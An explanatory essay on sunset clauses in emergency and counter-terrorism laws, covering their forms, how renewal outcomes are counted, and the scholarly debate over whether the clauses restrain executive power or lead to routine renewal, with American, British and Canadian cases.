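# Sunset clauses in emergency and security laws: how often they end the powers they limit

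## How a sunset clause works and how its outcome is judged

A sunset clause ends a law, or a power it grants, on a set date unless the legislature acts to continue it. Legislatures attach these clauses especially to emergency and security laws, which they often pass in a hurry. In 2020, the British Parliament passed its Coronavirus Bill in about four days, and the Scottish Parliament passed a similar bill in one.

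English statutes contained sunset clauses by 1500, according to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2022), a study by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze for a British foundation that works with parliaments. From 1689 Parliament passed a series of acts suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court test one's detention. All had expiry dates, and until 1777 they lasted five months on average, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). In the United States, the Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, expired on the last day of John Adams's presidency. Sunset clauses became prominent again in the counter-terrorism laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then in pandemic laws. Molloy and colleagues also mention artificial intelligence, genetics and bioethics as fields where lawmakers are too unsure of a rule's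 effects to want to make it permanent.

How often the date really ends the power is a matter of dispute, partly because the people who argue about it count different things.

### What happens if nobody acts

A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while an ordinary law stays in force until the legislature repeals it. The two can grant the same power in the same words. As Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation*, they differ only in what the law will be if the legislature does nothing.

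The change matters because passing legislation is hard. Suppose one house of the US Congress wants to keep a surveillance power and the other wants to end it. Repeal and renewal both need the agreement of both houses, so a permanent power would survive, while one that had reached its deadline would end. Elbridge Gerry argued in the First Congress, during a debate on whether an import tax should expire, that without a sunset clause the president or a single house could block a repeal.

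Gersen argues that opponents of a three-year law have little reason to fight for its repeal in the second year, because they can wait and block its renewal more easily. A temporary power may therefore meet less resistance before its deadline than a permanent one would. The effect should be weak at first for a ten-year law, since the people affected will treat the law as permanent until the deadline is near.

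When a temporary law expires, the older permanent law applies again. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept that permanent law, rather than on the temporary policy itself. On this account, a legislature could let one power expire because the older rule is workable, but renew an equally unpopular power because its expiry would leave a gap in the law.

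### From enactment to the vote

A legislature that grants a temporary power, often in haste, keeps the right to decide again when it knows more. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast Track Legislation* (2009) recommended this as the norm for bills that the government rushes through Parliament. Such laws would expire unless Parliament renewed them or replaced them through the ordinary procedure, and a review would follow within one year if possible and two at most. The government preferred to judge each bill on its merits, arguing that an expiry date can unsettle people who need to know what the law will be.

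While the power is in force, someone has to assess how it is working. Molloy and colleagues distinguish between monitoring, which is the continuous collection of data on how officials apply the law, and review, which is an assessment at a particular moment of whether the law's provisions are working. Evaluation is broader and measures the whole act against its policy aims. As the deadline approaches, the government decides whether to ask for an extension, and the legislature votes.

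*New Clause 1* (2000), a TheyWorkForYou transcript, records British MPs debating a clause that set out the full sunset cycle. The act would expire after five years unless, during the fifth, a minister made an order continuing it for five more. The minister would have to lay a draft of the order before Parliament with a review of the previous five years, and both houses would have to approve the draft. Many enacted sunset clauses set an expiry date and require a vote to renew the law, but don't require a review.

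### Four forms

The strictest form is a fixed date that only a new statute can change. Section 224 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the American counter-terrorism law of 2001, set most of the act's surveillance title to expire on 31 December 2005. Neither the president nor a congressional committee could extend the date under that section, so Congress had to pass a new law to keep the powers.

Other laws set an expiry date that ministers can extend, or that the legislature can extend by a simple resolution. Certain investigative powers in Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 were due to expire on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006, but both houses could extend them by resolution for up to five years, with no new bill. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 was due to expire after two years, but ministers could end it earlier or extend it by six months. The Scottish act ran for six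 months, and the Scottish Parliament could extend it twice, by six months each time, to a maximum of eighteen months.

How much an extendable expiry date constrains a government depends on the procedure for extending it. In Britain a minister usually extends a power by order, and the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes two procedures for such orders. Under the affirmative procedure, both houses must approve the order, while under the negative procedure it becomes law after a set period unless one of them objects. A sunset clause makes expiry the default, but the negative procedure largely cancels that effect, because once the minister has made the order, the power continues if Parliament does nothing.

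A third form is annual continuation, in which a power lapses unless it is renewed each year. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 extended how long police could hold terrorism suspects before charging them. The longer limit would lapse after a year unless a minister, with the approval of each house of Parliament, made an order keeping it for up to another year. Each further extension needed a new order. Parliament also voted every year on whether to keep control orders, which it had introduced in 2005 to restrict terrorism suspects' movements and contacts.

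A review clause with no expiry date is the weakest form of sunset clause, and strictly speaking it is not one. It creates a duty to evaluate or report on a power, but the power continues whatever the report concludes. In TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 2* (2007), the transcript of a debate on regulators' penalties, a speaker described this approach as "we will look at how the system is operating", with no statement that the system will end. The speaker thought the lack of an expiry date was an advantage, because regulators might stop using a power that was about to disappear. Canada's Privacy Act gives a parliamentary committee the permanent task of reviewing how officials administer it. The committee had to undertake a comprehensive review by 1 July 1986 and then report to Parliament, but the review clause sets no date for the act to end.

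A law can also combine these forms. The Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and a vote every six months, and if the Commons had rejected the motion, ministers would have had to end the temporary provisions within 21 days. The term is also used loosely, and the University of Birmingham counts a provision that only triggers a review as a kind of sunset clause. Such provisions cannot expire, so they have to be left out when measuring how often temporary powers expire.

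### Savings clauses

A power can lapse during a police operation or a court case. A savings clause deals with this by letting orders or investigations begun under the power continue afterwards.

In a hypothetical country, the intelligence service may tap the telephones of suspected foreign agents with a judge's approval, but this power expires on 31 December 2030. On 1 November 2030, a judge approves a tap for six months. Without a savings clause, the service must stop the tap when the year ends. If a savings clause protects existing orders, the tap can run until the end of April 2031, but the service cannot obtain a new one. A broader clause might protect every investigation already open at the deadline, so the service could still request a new tap in 2033 in a case opened before 2031.

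Gersen quotes an early savings clause from the US Bankruptcy Act of 1800, which was to last about five years. Under that clause, the Act's expiry "shall not prevent the complete execution of any commission" issued beforehand. In Britain, ministers may attach savings to sunset provisions they write into secondary legislation, according to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013). Savings clauses matter a great deal when a surveillance power lapses, as Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did in 2026, so the date of a lapse is a poor guide to when officials last used a power. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can also keep affecting how people comply after it has expired.

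### What can happen at a deadline

The labels "renewed" and "expired" are too broad to describe what legislatures do. The table uses another invented example, a power that lets police hold a terrorism suspect without charge for fourteen days instead of the usual four. The power has a five-year deadline.

| Outcome | What happens to the fourteen-day power |
|---|---|
| Lapse for good | The deadline passes, the four-day limit returns, and the legislature never brings the power back. |
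| Lapse, then revival | The four-day limit returns, but three years later the legislature re-enacts the fourteen days. |
| Routine renewal | The legislature grants five more years on the same terms, without new evidence or serious debate. |
| Renewal with new limits | The power continues for five years, but police need a judge's consent after day seven. |
| Renewal with wider powers | The power continues for five years, and the maximum rises to 28 days. |
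| Made permanent | The legislature removes the deadline, so that only repeal can end the power. |
| Replacement by a similar law | The power ends, and a new law lets police confine the same suspects to their homes. |

Some cases are easy to classify. The Sedition Act lapsed in 1801, and the ten-year American ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004, after Congress failed to adopt proposals to make it permanent. Routine renewal is also easy to recognise. In 2016 a House of Commons committee spent 32 minutes debating whether to keep the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act for another five years. One MP present, Richard Arkless, complained that he had expected to learn how the measures had worked so far but had heard nothing about it.

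That act repealed the law on control orders in December 2011, after six years of annual renewals, and put another set of restrictions on suspects in its place. This outcome is harder to classify because the 2005 power ended in statute, but the state could still restrict suspects under a new name and some new terms. The 2005 power also ended by repeal rather than by reaching a deadline, as did the US Bankruptcy Act of 1800, which Congress repealed with two years still to run. A study that credits every such ending to the sunset clause will overstate how effective sunset clauses are.

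A lapse may also be temporary, because a legislature can revive the power years later. A study with a twelve-month follow-up will therefore classify more lapses as permanent than one with a ten-year follow-up.

### Why the unit of counting matters

Suppose 1,000 powers each face a deadline every few years, with a 10% chance of ending for good each time.

| Deadline | Powers facing it | Renewed | Ended | Ended so far |
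|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 900 | 810 | 90 | 190 |
| Third | 810 | 729 | 81 | 271 |
| Fourth | 729 | 656 | 73 | 344 |
| Fifth | 656 | 590 | 66 | 410 |

Legislatures have voted on renewal 4,095 times and approved it 3,685 times (90%), yet about 41% of the powers have ended. If the chance of a power ending at each deadline is *p*, the share that has ended after *n* deadlines is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 5, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or roughly 0.41. Both percentages describe the same record accurately, but the 90% counts votes and the 41% counts powers.

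The number of votes a power faces in a given period greatly affects its chance of ending. If the chance is 10% at each vote, a power that needs a vote every year has a 65% chance of ending within ten years, compared with 19% for one that needs a vote every five years. Annual votes may still be no better at ending powers, because legislators who vote every year may stop paying attention, which would make the chance at each vote much lower than 10%.

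The 41% also depends on a power being as likely to end at its fifth deadline as at its first. If renewal becomes a habit and the chance of ending halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, only about 18% of the powers will have ended after five deadlines. If legislatures bring back a quarter of the powers that ended in the original example, the share that stays ended falls from 41% to about 31%.

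Researchers also have to choose whether to count laws or the provisions inside them. The USA PATRIOT Act, for example, put the same deadline on 16 sections. If one act of Congress renews them all, that can count as one renewal or sixteen. A data set that mixes the two methods will give large statutes too much weight, and a study's expiry rate means little unless readers know which unit it is based on.

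Some scholars object to judging sunset clauses by how often they end the powers they limit. Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, notes that they have rarely ended anti-terrorism measures in Britain and Australia, and infers from parliamentary debates that they are meant to provide accountability by making parliament revisit exceptional measures that it passed in haste. John Finn, an American scholar quoted by Molloy and colleagues, likewise says that success "should not reduce to counting" repeals, and looks for better information and deliberation. The objection is reasonable, since renewal is sometimes the right decision. But sunset clauses can fail by this standard too, because a renewal after half an hour's uninformed debate provides little accountability.

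This literature contains three views of what sunset clauses achieve. Lauenroth (2025) argues in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that they restrain power by restoring to Congress some of the control that national security laws give the executive. Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that they make overzealous laws easier to pass and then fail to correct them, so the mistakes become entrenched. Molloy and colleagues argue that a sunset clause is a safeguard only if the law is clear about what ends and when, and a substantive review comes before the vote.

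## The view that sunset clauses restrain power

Defenders favor sunset clauses because security powers are hard to take back once officials have them. John Finn's 2010 article *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation*, on which Lauenroth draws heavily, credits the clauses with three benefits. The informational benefit is that legislators decide again when they know more. The deliberative benefit is that Congress, the executive and the public have to debate the power again. The distributive benefit is that power shifts from the executive to the legislature, and also between the legislature that passes a law and the later one that must decide whether to renew it.

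### Better information

Gersen gives the most detailed account of the informational benefit. Legislators should know at least as much at the deadline as when they passed the law, so if information alone determined policy, a second decision would make the best policy more likely.

A second decision is more useful when the first is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a legislature grants 1,000 emergency powers, of which 300 are mistakes. When it reviews them at the deadline, it ends four in five of the mistakes but also one in ten of the sound powers. It therefore ends 240 bad powers and 70 good ones. If only 50 of the powers had been mistakes, the same review would end 40 bad powers and 95 good ones. Gersen accordingly favours temporary laws where uncertainty is high. Where the first decision was probably right, a second vote mostly adds work and gives opponents a chance to end a sound policy.

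Fear is another reason to delay a long-term commitment. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind, so they often overestimate a risk just after a disaster. Some scholars would therefore slow legislators down with cumbersome procedures. Gersen doubts that politicians can resist public pressure after an attack, and thinks that they sometimes shouldn't, because the public may have underestimated the danger beforehand. A temporary law lets legislators act at once and put off long-term commitment until the fear has had time to fade.

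Gersen also argues that temporary laws discourage people who know more than legislators from misleading them. A lobbyist who must return to Congress in three years is more likely to be punished for misleading it than one who needs its approval only once. Venture capitalists use a similar method when they pay a new company in instalments and keep the right to stop. The reasoning should also apply to an intelligence agency that wants its powers renewed, but only if legislators eventually find out that the agency misled them, which secrecy makes less likely.

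Legislators may also ignore what they learn. Congress extended a tax credit for employers who hired certain workers, and then made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. Yet it let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992. Gersen (2007) concluded from cases like these that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was the norm, but noted that nobody had done a comprehensive empirical study. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

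### Who has to make the case

The deliberative argument is as old as the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. In *Federalist* 26, Alexander Hamilton argued that this rule would oblige legislators to reconsider the army at least every two years and vote on it publicly. He expected the opposition to use each vote to alert the public. He also argued that an army large enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so the legislature and the executive would have to conspire throughout that time.

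Gersen finds it plausible, but not obviously true, that a harmful coalition is harder to hold together for several votes than for one. Legislators may examine a temporary law less closely at each renewal, and they might well repeal a permanent law that clearly harmed the public. A deadline does at least put the subject on the agenda. Gersen cites research showing that expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992.

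Lauenroth argues that security laws need sunset clauses more than other laws do, because four conditions let the executive expand the powers they grant. Courts usually decline to judge security decisions. Members of Congress avoid votes that could later embarrass them. During the American air campaign in Libya, for example, congressional leaders privately supported the strikes but refused to take up a bill authorising them. Presidents interpret their powers broadly and veto attempts to limit them. Secrecy also keeps Congress from learning how officials use the powers.

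A sunset clause does nothing about the courts, but Lauenroth expects it to ease the other three conditions. Members can no longer avoid the issue, since doing nothing ends the power. Officials must persuade a majority by a set date, so they have reason to use the power carefully and disclose more about it. In 2023, for example, the government declassified an unprecedented number of documents about Section 702 as the law's deadline approached. Outside security law, the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes periodic reviews of American state boards as a bargaining tool that legislatures can use to reduce the executive's influence over those boards.

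### The veto arithmetic

The distributive argument is based on the number of votes it takes to end a power. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can revoke a statutory power only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A president who wants to keep the power can veto the bill, and Congress then needs two thirds of each chamber to override.

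To renew a power before it expires, its supporters must instead win a majority in the House and, for an ordinary bill, sixty votes in the Senate to end a filibuster (blocking a vote by prolonging debate). The table assumes that every member votes and that the president wants to keep the power.

| | Permanent power | Power at its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that can end it | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 218 representatives, or 41 senators, or no vote at all |
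| Votes that can save it | 146 representatives or 34 senators, by upholding a veto | 218 representatives and 60 senators, by passing a renewal |

Lauenroth says forty senators can block a renewal, but forty opponents would leave the sixty votes needed to end a filibuster.

The same arithmetic helps a majority that wants to restrict a power without ending it. Lauenroth imagines that the 2001 authorization for the war on terrorism is about to lapse, and that Congress renews it with a clause forbidding its use in Iran. The president cannot veto that clause alone and must either sign the whole bill or lose the authorization. Lauenroth expects a rational president to sign. If the authorization were permanent, the president could veto a bill adding the restriction and keep the authorization as it was.

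### When a renewal can pass

Jason Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) identifies a few people whose preferences are particularly important to renewal, including the president, the median member of the House majority, and the senator who would cast the 60th vote. To estimate the chance of renewal, Oh combines the votes on the original law with information about how these key figures have changed since then. He predicts the votes of members who have since joined Congress from their colleagues' past votes.

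A simplified example with invented numbers shows why renewal depends on the law that would apply after a lapse. The scale measures the state's surveillance powers from 0 (none) to 100 (unlimited). A temporary law stands at 70, and if it lapses, an older law at 20 applies again. The 60th senator's ideal policy is 40, the median House member's is 60 and the president's is 80. Each prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal.

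A renewal at 70 fails because it is 30 points from the senator's position, while the older law is only 20 points away. But the senator and the other two members all prefer anything between 20 and 60 to the older law, so a narrower law at 55 can pass. The table shows the results of changing the position of the older law and then that of the senator. It omits the House median, who never changes the result.

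| Older law | 60th senator's ideal | Senator prefers to the older law | President prefers to the older law | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 to 80 | 0 to 100 | Renewal can pass unchanged at 70 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 100 | Renewal can pass only below 60 |
| 45 | 40 | 35 to 45 | 45 to 100 | Lapse |
| 20 | 15 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 100 | Lapse |

The third row has the same temporary law and politicians as the second, but the older law is now at 45. The senator would accept only a weaker law and the president only a stronger one, so nothing can replace the older law. In the last row, the older law is back at 20, but an election has moved the 60th senator to 15, so the power still lapses. Oh calls the range in which nobody can change the existing law the gridlock zone. It runs from 40 to 80 with the original senator and from 15 to 80 after the election.

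If Congress had made the law permanent at 70, it would have stayed there in all four cases, because the president would have vetoed any weaker law (ignoring overrides). A sunset clause can therefore restrain a power even when Congress renews it, as in the second row, where renewal requires a narrower law. It restrains least in the first row, where a lapse would leave the state with nothing. Security powers that fill a large gap in the law are in that position, so a sunset clause may do least to limit the powers that officials find hardest to give up. A single scale also leaves out parts of real politics, such as trading votes on one issue for votes on another, which Oh discusses separately.

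### Two authorizations for war

Lauenroth's main evidence is the history of two powers that had no deadline. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against anyone who had planned, committed or aided them, or harboured those who did. It rejected a broader draft from President George W. Bush that would have covered future terrorism in general. Some members thought the limits on targets would be enough, and Representative John Conyers told colleagues that Congress could change the authorisation later.

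Presidents have since cited it nearly forty times to justify force against groups in countries including Somalia, Yemen, Libya and Niger. In 2014 Barack Obama relied on it to fight the Islamic State, although many legal scholars thought it did not apply. Congress had discussed a revision for more than a year, but its leaders decided not to proceed. Lauenroth argues that Congress could not have avoided the decision if the law had expired in 2014, because doing nothing would have ended the legal basis for operations against both the Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

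The 2002 authorization for the war in Iraq allows a more direct comparison, because Congress voted on limiting it and then on ending it. In January 2020 an American airstrike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and the Trump administration cited the authorization as part of its legal justification. Congress then passed a resolution against unauthorized hostilities with Iran, by 55 votes to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House. The president vetoed it, and Congress could not override him. In 2021 the House voted by 268 to 161 to repeal the authorization, with President Biden's support, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

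Lauenroth reruns the 2021 vote as if the authorization had been due to lapse that December. If the same 268 members had voted against renewal, the authorization would have ended whatever the Senate did. The arithmetic is right, but members might not have voted the same way, because voting for a repeal bill that may stall in the Senate carries less risk than voting to end a war power on a known date.

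The 2014 case also shows a weakness in the bargaining argument. Lauenroth writes that a lapse then might have been politically disastrous for Congress. A president who expected members to fear that outcome could have vetoed a restricted renewal and waited for an unrestricted one. The sunset clause gives Congress more leverage only if enough members would let the power end.

Ten earlier war authorizations, almost a third of the total, had deadlines, according to Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact* (2015), a fact sheet from an American advocacy group. The limits included 18 months for Lebanon in 1983 and about five months for Somalia in 1993. The Obama administration also accepted the principle. In March 2015 its defence secretary, Ashton Carter, told senators that a three-year limit on a new authorization against the Islamic State would be "a sensible and principled provision". Lauenroth also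 disputes Berman's claim that sunset clauses help bad laws pass, pointing out that Congress passed the 2001 and 2002 authorizations without one.

### The risk of deadlock

Because a sunset clause ends a power when Congress fails to act, it can end useful powers as well as bad ones. Lauenroth concedes that Congress sometimes cannot agree even on a budget, which shuts down parts of the government, and that losing a surveillance power could do far more harm than closing the national parks. Lynch (2017), a former chief counsel to the House subcommittee that handled these laws, describes the problem from experience in *The Virtue of Sunsets?*. The Protect America Act, a temporary surveillance law of 2007, lapsed in February 2008, and Congress did not close the resulting gap in intelligence collection until July. In 2015, three other powers lapsed two days before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM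 Act.

Intelligence agencies also have to prepare to shut programmes down each time Congress approaches a deadline without a decision, even if it then renews the powers. In 2011 House members voted at least seven times, including on procedure, to extend one set of expiring powers. Even so, Lynch, who calls herself no fan of sunset clauses, acknowledges that they force Congress to legislate and make members learn how the programmes work.

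Lauenroth answers that a democracy should not keep a power that cannot win a majority. The framers of the Constitution wanted new laws to be hard to pass because the difficulty protects people from abuse, and Lauenroth sees no reason to make security laws easier to pass. But this answer doesn't cover the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block a renewal even if the other 59, most of the House and the president want it. Lauenroth admits that this could be a problem, and suggests that legislators consider the risk when deciding how often deadlines should fall and how close to elections.

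On war powers, Human Rights First argues that the president can still use force in self-defence against an imminent threat without an authorization, and that Congress can renew an authorization if the conflict continues. As evidence that Congress will do so, the group cites the PATRIOT Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which it says Congress refined and re-enacted at each deadline. This record suggests that a useful power is less likely to be lost, but because the powers continued, any restraint has to come from the changes Congress made at renewal.

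## The view that renewal becomes routine

Critics of sunset clauses think legislators seldom use a renewal to restrict a power. Berman argues that renewal debates in Congress fail because supporters of sunset clauses misjudge how the world will have changed by the deadline and underestimate the president's influence over counter-terrorism policy.

### The debate at the deadline

Supporters of sunset clauses expect that fear will have faded by the deadline and that legislators will know enough to correct an overreaction. Berman doubts that conditions improve so reliably, and argues that the president would have an outsized role even if they did.

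The fear may persist because the danger may have no clear end. In 1948 the American scholar Clinton Rossiter argued for giving the executive almost unchecked power in a crisis, trusting the legislature and the courts to take back their functions afterwards. The legal scholar Andrew Lynch, in *Legislating anti-terrorism*, replies that a return to normal is much easier after an identifiable moment of victory, which neither the Cold War nor the threat of terrorism has offered. In Parallel Parliament's *Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005* (2011), a transcript of a House of Lords debate on renewing control orders six years after Parliament created them, the government's speaker did not expect the threat to "diminish or change to any material extent in the near future".

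Reviews can also finish too late to inform the debate on renewal. Two Canadian parliamentary committees did not finish reviewing the Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 until March 2007, according to Roach's *Better Late than Never?* (2007). In February, Parliament had already debated whether to extend two of the act's powers. Forcese's *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law* adds that the Commons committee's membership changed after it heard most of the evidence and before it drafted its report, and that neither committee influenced the debate. Parliament still let both powers lapse, so a badly informed debate does not always end in renewal.

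The president's influence would remain a separate problem even if legislators were calm and well informed. The president directs the agencies that use the power, receives their assessments of the threat and can appeal to the public for renewal. In February 2023, ten months before Section 702's deadline, the White House announced its support for renewal. In April 2024, as Congress prepared to vote, the FBI director warned that requiring warrants to search the collected data for Americans' communications would endanger national security. Congress left out the warrant requirement, but added audits and written justifications, and ended nearly all FBI searches made only to investigate ordinary crime. Lauenroth regards this as a compromise after a serious debate. The outcome also partly fits Berman's account, since Congress rejected the main reform that the executive opposed.

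### What the case studies found

Finn described benefits that sunset clauses could bring but did not find them in his case studies of counter-terrorism laws. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) summarises his findings and those of a 2013 study by John Ip. In both sets of cases, the clauses produced neither more information nor more deliberation, and legislatures often extended the powers without discussing them further. When a power did end, the cause was often a political change unrelated to the clause.

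Some British renewal debates have drawn few participants. In 2003, four members of the House of Lords, including the minister proposing the renewal, spoke on whether to keep a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Only 13 MPs attended the first Commons debate on renewing control orders, in 2006. The University of Birmingham also quotes Baroness Neville-Jones, who told the Lords in 2009 that she could not support "a change with real potential implications for security" after such a short and uninformed debate. She was discussing the longer limit on detention before charge. She seems to have treated letting it lapse as the change that needed evidence, although the sunset clause had made lapse the default.

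Renewal remained routine when votes became less frequent. When Parliament replaced control orders in 2011, it also changed renewal from every year to every five years. A supporter of the bill said this would avoid what the MP Paul Goggins had called "constant arguing and bickering on this issue year after year", according to Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill Debate* (2011). Another MP, Richard Fuller, asked whether the five-yearly review would be more thorough than the annual ones, which he thought Parliament approved with little or no discussion. The minister, James Brokenshire, said he anticipated "a considered review".

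In *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (PSA Parliaments, 2016), Blackbourn describes a 32-minute committee meeting on renewing anti-terrorism powers. The government published its figures on the use of the powers ninety minutes before the meeting, and opposition members seem not to have known about the figures. Labour's speaker announced the party's support in her first sentence. Five days later, the full House of Commons approved the renewal without debate. Blackbourn calls this an unusually low point in a downward trend, but adds that the powers may have been useful enough to keep.

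These cases are good evidence that a deadline does not guarantee a serious debate. They are weaker evidence that sunset clauses achieve nothing, because they include no comparison with similar permanent powers. Thirteen MPs is a poor attendance, but without a deadline there might have been no debate that year.

The end of control orders supports the finding about outside causes. In the 2011 Lords debate, the government's speaker said the review that led to their replacement came from a commitment made before the 2010 election. Annual renewal votes had not ended the orders, so the change of government probably mattered more than the deadline.

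### Normalization and the ratchet

The legal scholar Oren Gross has a different explanation for routine renewal, which is that people get used to emergency powers. Motsenok and colleagues, citing Gross and Finn, call this normalization. The line between an emergency and normal life proves less clear than legislators expected, the power becomes part of ordinary government, and officials often extend it to matters unrelated to terrorism.

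Suppose that after a bombing a country lets police search anyone near an airport without needing grounds for suspicion. Ten years later, many officers have never worked without the power. When the government proposes similar searches at football stadiums, legislators compare them with the airport searches rather than with the law before the bombing. People also tend to prefer the way things already are, which would make the power even harder to remove.

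Fear and normalization can both lead to renewal, but they should produce different debates. Frightened legislators would attend in large numbers and talk about the threat, while those who had become used to the power would stay away, as most British MPs did in 2006. If attendance stayed high and officials used the power only for its original purpose, normalization would be a poor explanation for its renewal.

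The ratchet theory is the broader claim that each emergency increases the executive's power, which never falls all the way back. It is named after a mechanism that turns in only one direction. If executive power starts at 10 on some scale, one emergency might raise it to 30 before it falls to 20, and the next might raise it to 40 before it falls to 30.

The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) reject this theory in *Accommodating Emergencies*, though they set out to defend courts that defer to the executive in emergencies, not to assess sunset clauses. Their main objection is that the theory gives no mechanism that would let power rise but stop it from falling. They also argue that it makes implausible assumptions about how rationally people consent to new powers, since people who expected a power to outlast the emergency would have reason to refuse it at the start.

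Posner and Vermeule also think that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than emergencies do. If they are right, executive power should grow in quiet years as well, rather than mostly in jumps after attacks and wars. They also point to the growth of individual rights as a possible opposing trend.

Mark Tushnet, another American legal scholar, replied in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004) that an emergency can have two effects. It can provide new information about a policy's costs and benefits, and it can loosen the political constraints on leaders. Leaders who already wanted a policy may then get it passed by exploiting errors in how voters think about risk.

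Posner and Vermeule (2004) agree in *Emergencies and Political Change* that constraints loosen, but argue that the results are often good. They credit the American Civil War with the emancipation of slaves and the Great Depression with social security. These cases show that a policy's survival after an emergency does not prove it was a mistake. The examples are weaker evidence about surveillance or detention, where secrecy can hide the harm.

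A sunset clause is supposed to make a power easier to take away, which makes the objection about mechanisms harder to answer. Anyone who thinks renewal becomes routine has to explain who keeps renewing the power and why.

### Blame after an attack

Legislators have a personal reason to renew a power even if they doubt it works. Voters may blame members who opposed renewal if an attack follows a lapse, whether or not the power would have prevented it. If an attack happens while the power is in force, members who voted to renew it can say they did what they could.

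A simple model with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the chance of an attack before the next election is 5% with the power in force. If an attack happens, a member who voted to end the power loses 100 points of support, and one who voted to renew it loses 10. If the power is useless, the chance of an attack stays at 5% after a lapse. The expected loss is 5 points for ending the power and 0.5 for renewing it, a difference of 4.5. If the power is useful and a lapse would raise the chance to 6%, the difference is 5.5. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for voters who would take 100 points from every member after an attack, regardless of how the member voted.

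| | Extra expected loss from ending a useless power | Extra expected loss from ending a useful power |
|---|---|---|
| Voters mainly blame members who ended the power | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Voters blame all members equally | 0 points | 1 point |

Suppose that ending either power would win half a point from voters who care about civil liberties. A member who thought only of re-election would end only the useless power if blame were equal, but would keep both if blame were unequal, even after new evidence that one of them did not work.

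In *Parallel Parliament's Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism (2011)*, the transcript of a Commons debate, a minister called it "irresponsible" to let control orders lapse before their replacements were ready, even though the government had already decided to abolish the orders. A lapse can draw blame even without an attack. After Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, an opinion piece, The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, complained that the government had deprived the National Security Agency of its most powerful tool against cyberattacks using new AI models. However, one commentator's criticism is not evidence of how voters would react.

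If legislators renew powers because they fear blame for a later attack, those facing close elections should support renewal more often than those in safe seats, and should talk more about future attacks than about the power's results. It would count against this explanation if an attack followed a lapse and opponents of renewal did no worse at the polls than supporters. A sunset clause may reduce the blame, because a power can lapse without a vote that identifies who ended it.

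### Secrecy

The agency that wants a renewal usually holds most of the evidence about how the power has worked. It can publish its successes and keep its failures classified, sometimes legitimately, because details could reveal its sources. Legislators then have to trust the agency or reject a power whose value they cannot check. Roach reports that earlier Canadian reviews of security laws, including the five-year review of the act governing the country's intelligence service, also had trouble obtaining secret information.

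The best evidence for this mechanism comes from Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section seven times, according to *Sunsets Need Sunshine*, a Just Security commentary written when Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015. That act restricted the collection two years after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed it. The commentary argues that the act needed both the sunset clause and Snowden's disclosures to pass.

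The timing supports this, since seven renewals passed without comparable reform and the disclosures led to the new law only when a deadline arrived. Lynch, the former House counsel, thinks Congress might have left the programme intact if there had been no deadline. Secrecy can therefore make a renewal routine even when many legislators would object to the programme if they knew about it.

If secrecy explains why renewal becomes routine, legislators should be repeating the agency's claims about a power's value without being able to cite independent figures. Secrecy would be a poor explanation if an outside body with full access published both errors and successes well before the vote, and legislators used its findings. The 2023 debate on Section 702 came closer to this second case, because two oversight bodies published detailed reports and the government declassified documents. Lauenroth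 calls such openness highly unusual for a national security power.

### Short extensions and must-pass bills

Congressional leaders who cannot agree on changes to a power can extend it as it is for a few weeks or months. This suits members who are content with the existing law, since it stays in force while the argument continues. Members who want reform may accept the extension because they have been promised a later debate or fear a lapse. If leaders wait until the last few hours before the power expires, members have no time to consider amendments and must either extend the existing law or let it lapse.

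*Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), a newsletter from the American law firm Wiley, reports that Congress usually responded to calls for reform of foreign intelligence surveillance by keeping the existing powers until it adopted reforms, often extending them for limited periods. But in 2020 it let three powers lapse. In April 2026 it extended Section 702 twice in ten days. The second extension passed hours before the deadline and moved it to June, according to *FISA 702 doesn’t need brinkmanship — it needs a clock*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

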